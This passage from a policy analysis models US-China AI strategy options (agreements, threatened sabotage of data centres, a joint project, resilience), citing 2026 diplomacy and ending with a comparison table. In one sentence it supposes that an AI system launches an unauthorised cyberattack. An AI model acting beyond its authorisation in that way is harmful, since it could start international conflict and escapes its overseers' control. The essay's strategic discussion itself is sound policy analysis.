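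The temptation to cheat on an agreement depends on the game. The Roussel model produces a prisoner's dilemma when AI is powerful, rivals are hostile and C is 1. In that case, an agreement can last only if inspectors would probably catch a breach in time. When rivals are less hostile, the model produces a trust game, in which neither country wants to cheat and inspections mainly serve to reassure them. Relying on reassurance alone can be dangerous, though. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspections, and then ran a very large secret weapons programme.

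Suppose that an agreement with China, if both sides keep it, gives the United States a 70 per cent chance of eventually coming first and a 4 per cent risk of catastrophe. If China cheats without being caught, those figures become 40 and 12 per cent. With powerful AI and a hostile China, the agreement is better than racing as long as the chance of undetected cheating is below about 35 per cent. With a less hostile China, that threshold rises to 84 per cent. An agreement can therefore be worth signing even with a rival that a country doesn't trust, but the country needs better inspections the more it fears that rival.

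With modest AI, all the risks are a tenth as large, and an agreement gains much less. Against a hostile China, an agreement is better than racing only if the chance of a successful breach is under about 5 per cent. Against a less hostile China, the limit is 47 per cent, but even a perfectly kept agreement gains only 0.016, which expensive inspections could cancel out.

No such agreement exists. When Xi visited Washington in September 2026, the two governments set up a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits, and agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to a White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that they also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. The incident channel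 doesn't limit what either country builds, but it could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, for example if one country mistook an AI system's unauthorised cyberattack for one ordered by the other's government.

A week after the summit, The Star published *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump opposed global regulation of AI, while Xi called for their countries to coordinate on safety and keep the technology under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Xi gave up nothing by saying this, and his position suits a country that is behind. But his statement makes it harder to argue that China has refused to discuss AI safety.

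They did agree that humans should take part in any military decision that uses AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes Bessent as saying this had "nothing to do with competition". The promise addresses one path to war, and neither side has announced a way to verify compliance. In the same week, the Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

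The diplomacy so far has reduced r slightly and has probably barely changed the chance that China races. It has also given officials from both countries a regular place to meet, which they would need before negotiating anything more ambitious.

### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

A country that cannot trust its rival to hold back might threaten to stop it by force. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, proposed this in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) with Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, the founder of Scale AI. They call it mutual assured AI malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. The threat is meant to work as follows:

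1. Each country spies on the other's most advanced AI projects.
2. If one of them appears to be making a bid for dominance, the other secretly damages its training runs.
3. If that fails, it moves on to open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply, and finally to physical attacks.
4. Each country knows that the other would do this, so neither makes the attempt.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the great powers are already in this position, because data centres are large, fragile and hard to hide. They want governments to make it more stable by explaining in advance how they would respond to each step and by building data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people. They also want the United States to keep competing in chips and military technology.

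Deterrence is attractive because it does not require trust or a treaty. It lowers the conversion probability, d, because a country that can damage its rival's AI is harder to dominate. But threats also raise the risk of war, which the formula counts in r. Suppose deterrence cuts d from 0.9 to 0.4 and lets the United States develop AI at the slower, safer pace. Against a hostile China, deterrence then beats racing if the threats add less than about 5.8 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe. Against a less hostile China, an ordinary slowdown already beats racing, and threats improve on the slowdown only if they add less than 2.8 points.

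China could sabotage American data centres for the same reason, so the threat also constrains the United States. The leader has more to lose from such a rule than the follower. An official who wants American dominance would therefore have to give up that aim to gain protection from Chinese dominance.

Drawing the red line is one of the main difficulties, because AI improves step by step, whereas a nuclear attack is a single unmistakable event. In a passage that Lifland quotes, Amodei describes AI's role in improving AI as a broad spectrum. At one end, companies use models to filter data, as they have done for years, and at the other, a model might build its own successor without human involvement. A government would have to choose a point in between at which to attack. It would have to bomb or hack a rival over routine research if it set the line early, but might miss its chance if it set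 the line late.

Errors in detection add to the problem. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance in a given year that China is making a secret bid for dominance, and that American intelligence would detect 80 per cent of real bids but raise a false alarm in 10 per cent of the years without one. An alarm would then have only about a 30 per cent chance of being correct, so most attacks under such a rule would take place when China was not making a bid. Monitoring could also miss a real bid, because a developer might make a decisive advance in its methods without using more electricity or chips.

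Even a well-aimed attack could lead to war, because the target might regard the loss of a data centre worth tens of billions of dollars as an act of war, especially if people died. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang rely on both sides' fear of war to keep the early steps limited. But a covert attack may only slow a project, and each failure pushes the attacker towards something more violent. Threatening sabotage is also easier than ensuring it works, because the target can keep copies of its models elsewhere, spread its computing over many sites or move it underground. The more it does so, the larger an attack has to be.

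Supporters can answer that the danger exists whether or not anyone names it. If a country would attack to avoid being dominated, its government makes a surprise less likely by saying so clearly. This is a good reason for the two governments to discuss their red lines, but a weaker reason to rely on sabotage as the main protection, because Rendall and colleagues may be right that leaders would not believe in the danger until it was too late to act.

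Modest AI would give neither side a reason to take such risks. Threats that halved the conversion probability would beat racing only if they added less than about half a percentage point of risk, at either level of hostility.

### A joint international project

The United States and China could also build the most powerful AI together. A shared project would remove the reason to hurry, since no rival would be close behind. Researchers from both countries could delay a system until they were satisfied that it was safe. Each government could see what the other's scientists were doing, at least inside the project.

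Under this option, the US no longer risks losing a race, but China might take over the project. Suppose the project carries a 4 per cent risk of catastrophe, and success without a Chinese takeover is worth as much to Americans as a safe American win. If AI is powerful and China is hostile, the project is better than racing when the chance of a takeover is below about 46 per cent. If China is less hostile, the project would be better even if a takeover were certain, because a Chinese victory would do less harm than the extra risk from racing.

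Those results assume that the project exists and that both countries have stopped competing with it. The two countries would have to agree on where to put the computers, who could order the staff to stop and what each country could take home. China would learn a great deal about American methods. Either country could use what it had learned to race with a better chance than before, by leaving the project or by running a secret national programme. A joint project therefore needs a shared institution as well as most of the verification that an agreement needs.

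The United States proposed something like this for nuclear energy in the Baruch Plan of 1946. An international authority would have controlled dangerous nuclear work everywhere, and the United States would have given up its bombs once the controls were in place. The Soviet Union wanted the Americans to disarm first, and the plan failed. AI could produce the same dispute over who gives up an advantage first. The dispute would be less severe if the countries had similar AI capabilities, because the leader would have less to give up.

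The case for an international project depends as much on its chance of success as on its benefits. The 2024 forum analysis favoured campaigning for one if that chance was at least 20 per cent. Even that looks optimistic in late 2026, because the American president opposes global rules for AI. Smaller versions are more plausible. The American and Chinese governments could jointly test dangerous models or share methods of preventing loss of control, which would lower r without giving either country the other's best systems. Democracies could also form a project without China. That might reduce racing among American companies and their allies, but China could see it as a bigger American effort to win the race.

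With modest AI, a joint project would mainly replace useful commercial competition with a large bureaucracy. Leaving aside any danger of a takeover, it would be worse than racing if sharing deprived Americans of more than about 6 per cent of the value of a safe win against a hostile China, or 3 per cent against a less hostile one.

### Competing on use and resilience

The United States could compete hard with China without trying to be the first to build the most dangerous systems. It could concentrate on putting good AI into factories, hospitals, schools and the armed forces, and on making the country harder to attack. Bauschard complains that people who talk about an AI race neglect manufacturing, energy, engineering talent, alliances and the deployment of AI, all of which help determine a country's power. China already puts much of its effort into these areas. Qi quotes a JPMorgan analysis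 which found that the United States still led in capability but that China was "competing aggressively on cost, openness and distribution".

Resilience means reducing the harm that a rival's AI, or anyone's, can do. The government could pay for faster repairs to vulnerable software, backup controls for the electricity grid, stocks of protective equipment against engineered diseases, and more dispersed military forces. These measures lower d, because a Chinese lead gives China less power over a country it cannot easily disrupt. They can also lower r and C by making accidents and misuse less likely to become catastrophes. None of them requires China's consent, and they remain useful even if the forecasts about superintelligence are wrong.

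According to AsiaOne, Bessent argues for the opposite approach, saying that a technological lead is the best defence against cyberattacks that use dangerous Chinese models. He has a point, since defenders can use a stronger model to find weaknesses before attackers do. But a lead protects Americans only if someone turns it into working defences. The owner of a hospital network, for example, still has to install the fixes.

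With powerful AI and a hostile China, a slower and safer pace at the frontier is better than racing if resilience cuts d from 0.9 to below about 0.73. Resilience might achieve that if AI's power came mainly through cyberattacks and drones, but this is much less likely if superintelligence could invent weapons that nobody had prepared for. In a world where superintelligence is possible and easy to copy, Sullivan and Feldman pair resilience with a defensive race rather than treating it as a substitute. Against a less hostile China, the slower pace is better than racing even without resilience.

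The case for competing on use is strongest if AI's power is modest. In the earlier example, racing had an advantage of only 0.026 against a hostile China and 0.002 against a less hostile one. If wider use of AI brought larger gains through higher incomes and better services, competing on use would be better. But Leicht and Singer (2026) warn in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* that most institutions, including governments, cannot keep up with AI, and the work of spreading and defending it falls largely on those institutions.

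### The options compared

The table shows when each option beats racing in the worked example. Governments can also combine options, for instance by using part of a lead to work on safety while they negotiate and strengthen their defences. "Points" are percentage points of catastrophe risk.

| Option | Powerful AI, hostile China | Powerful AI, less hostile China | Modest AI, hostile China | Modest AI, less hostile China |
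|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping alone | Never | Never | Never | Never |
| Spending two months of a lead on safety | If it cuts risk by over 1.9 points | If it cuts risk by over 0.6 points | If it cuts risk by almost a third | If it cuts risk by about a tenth |
| Verified agreement | If a successful breach is under 35% likely | If a successful breach is under 84% likely | Hardly ever: a breach must be under 5% likely | If a breach is under 47% likely and inspections are cheap |
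| Threatened sabotage | If it adds under 5.8 points | Possibly, but a plain slowdown is better unless it adds under 2.8 points | Hardly ever: it must add under 0.5 points | Hardly ever: it must add under 0.5 points |
| Joint project | If it can be formed and a Chinese takeover is under 46% likely | If it can be formed | Only if sharing costs under 6% of a win's value | Only if sharing costs under 3% of a win's value |
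| Use and resilience, with a slower frontier | If defences cut d below 0.73 | Yes, even with weak defences | If wider use is worth over 2.6% of a win's value | Almost always |
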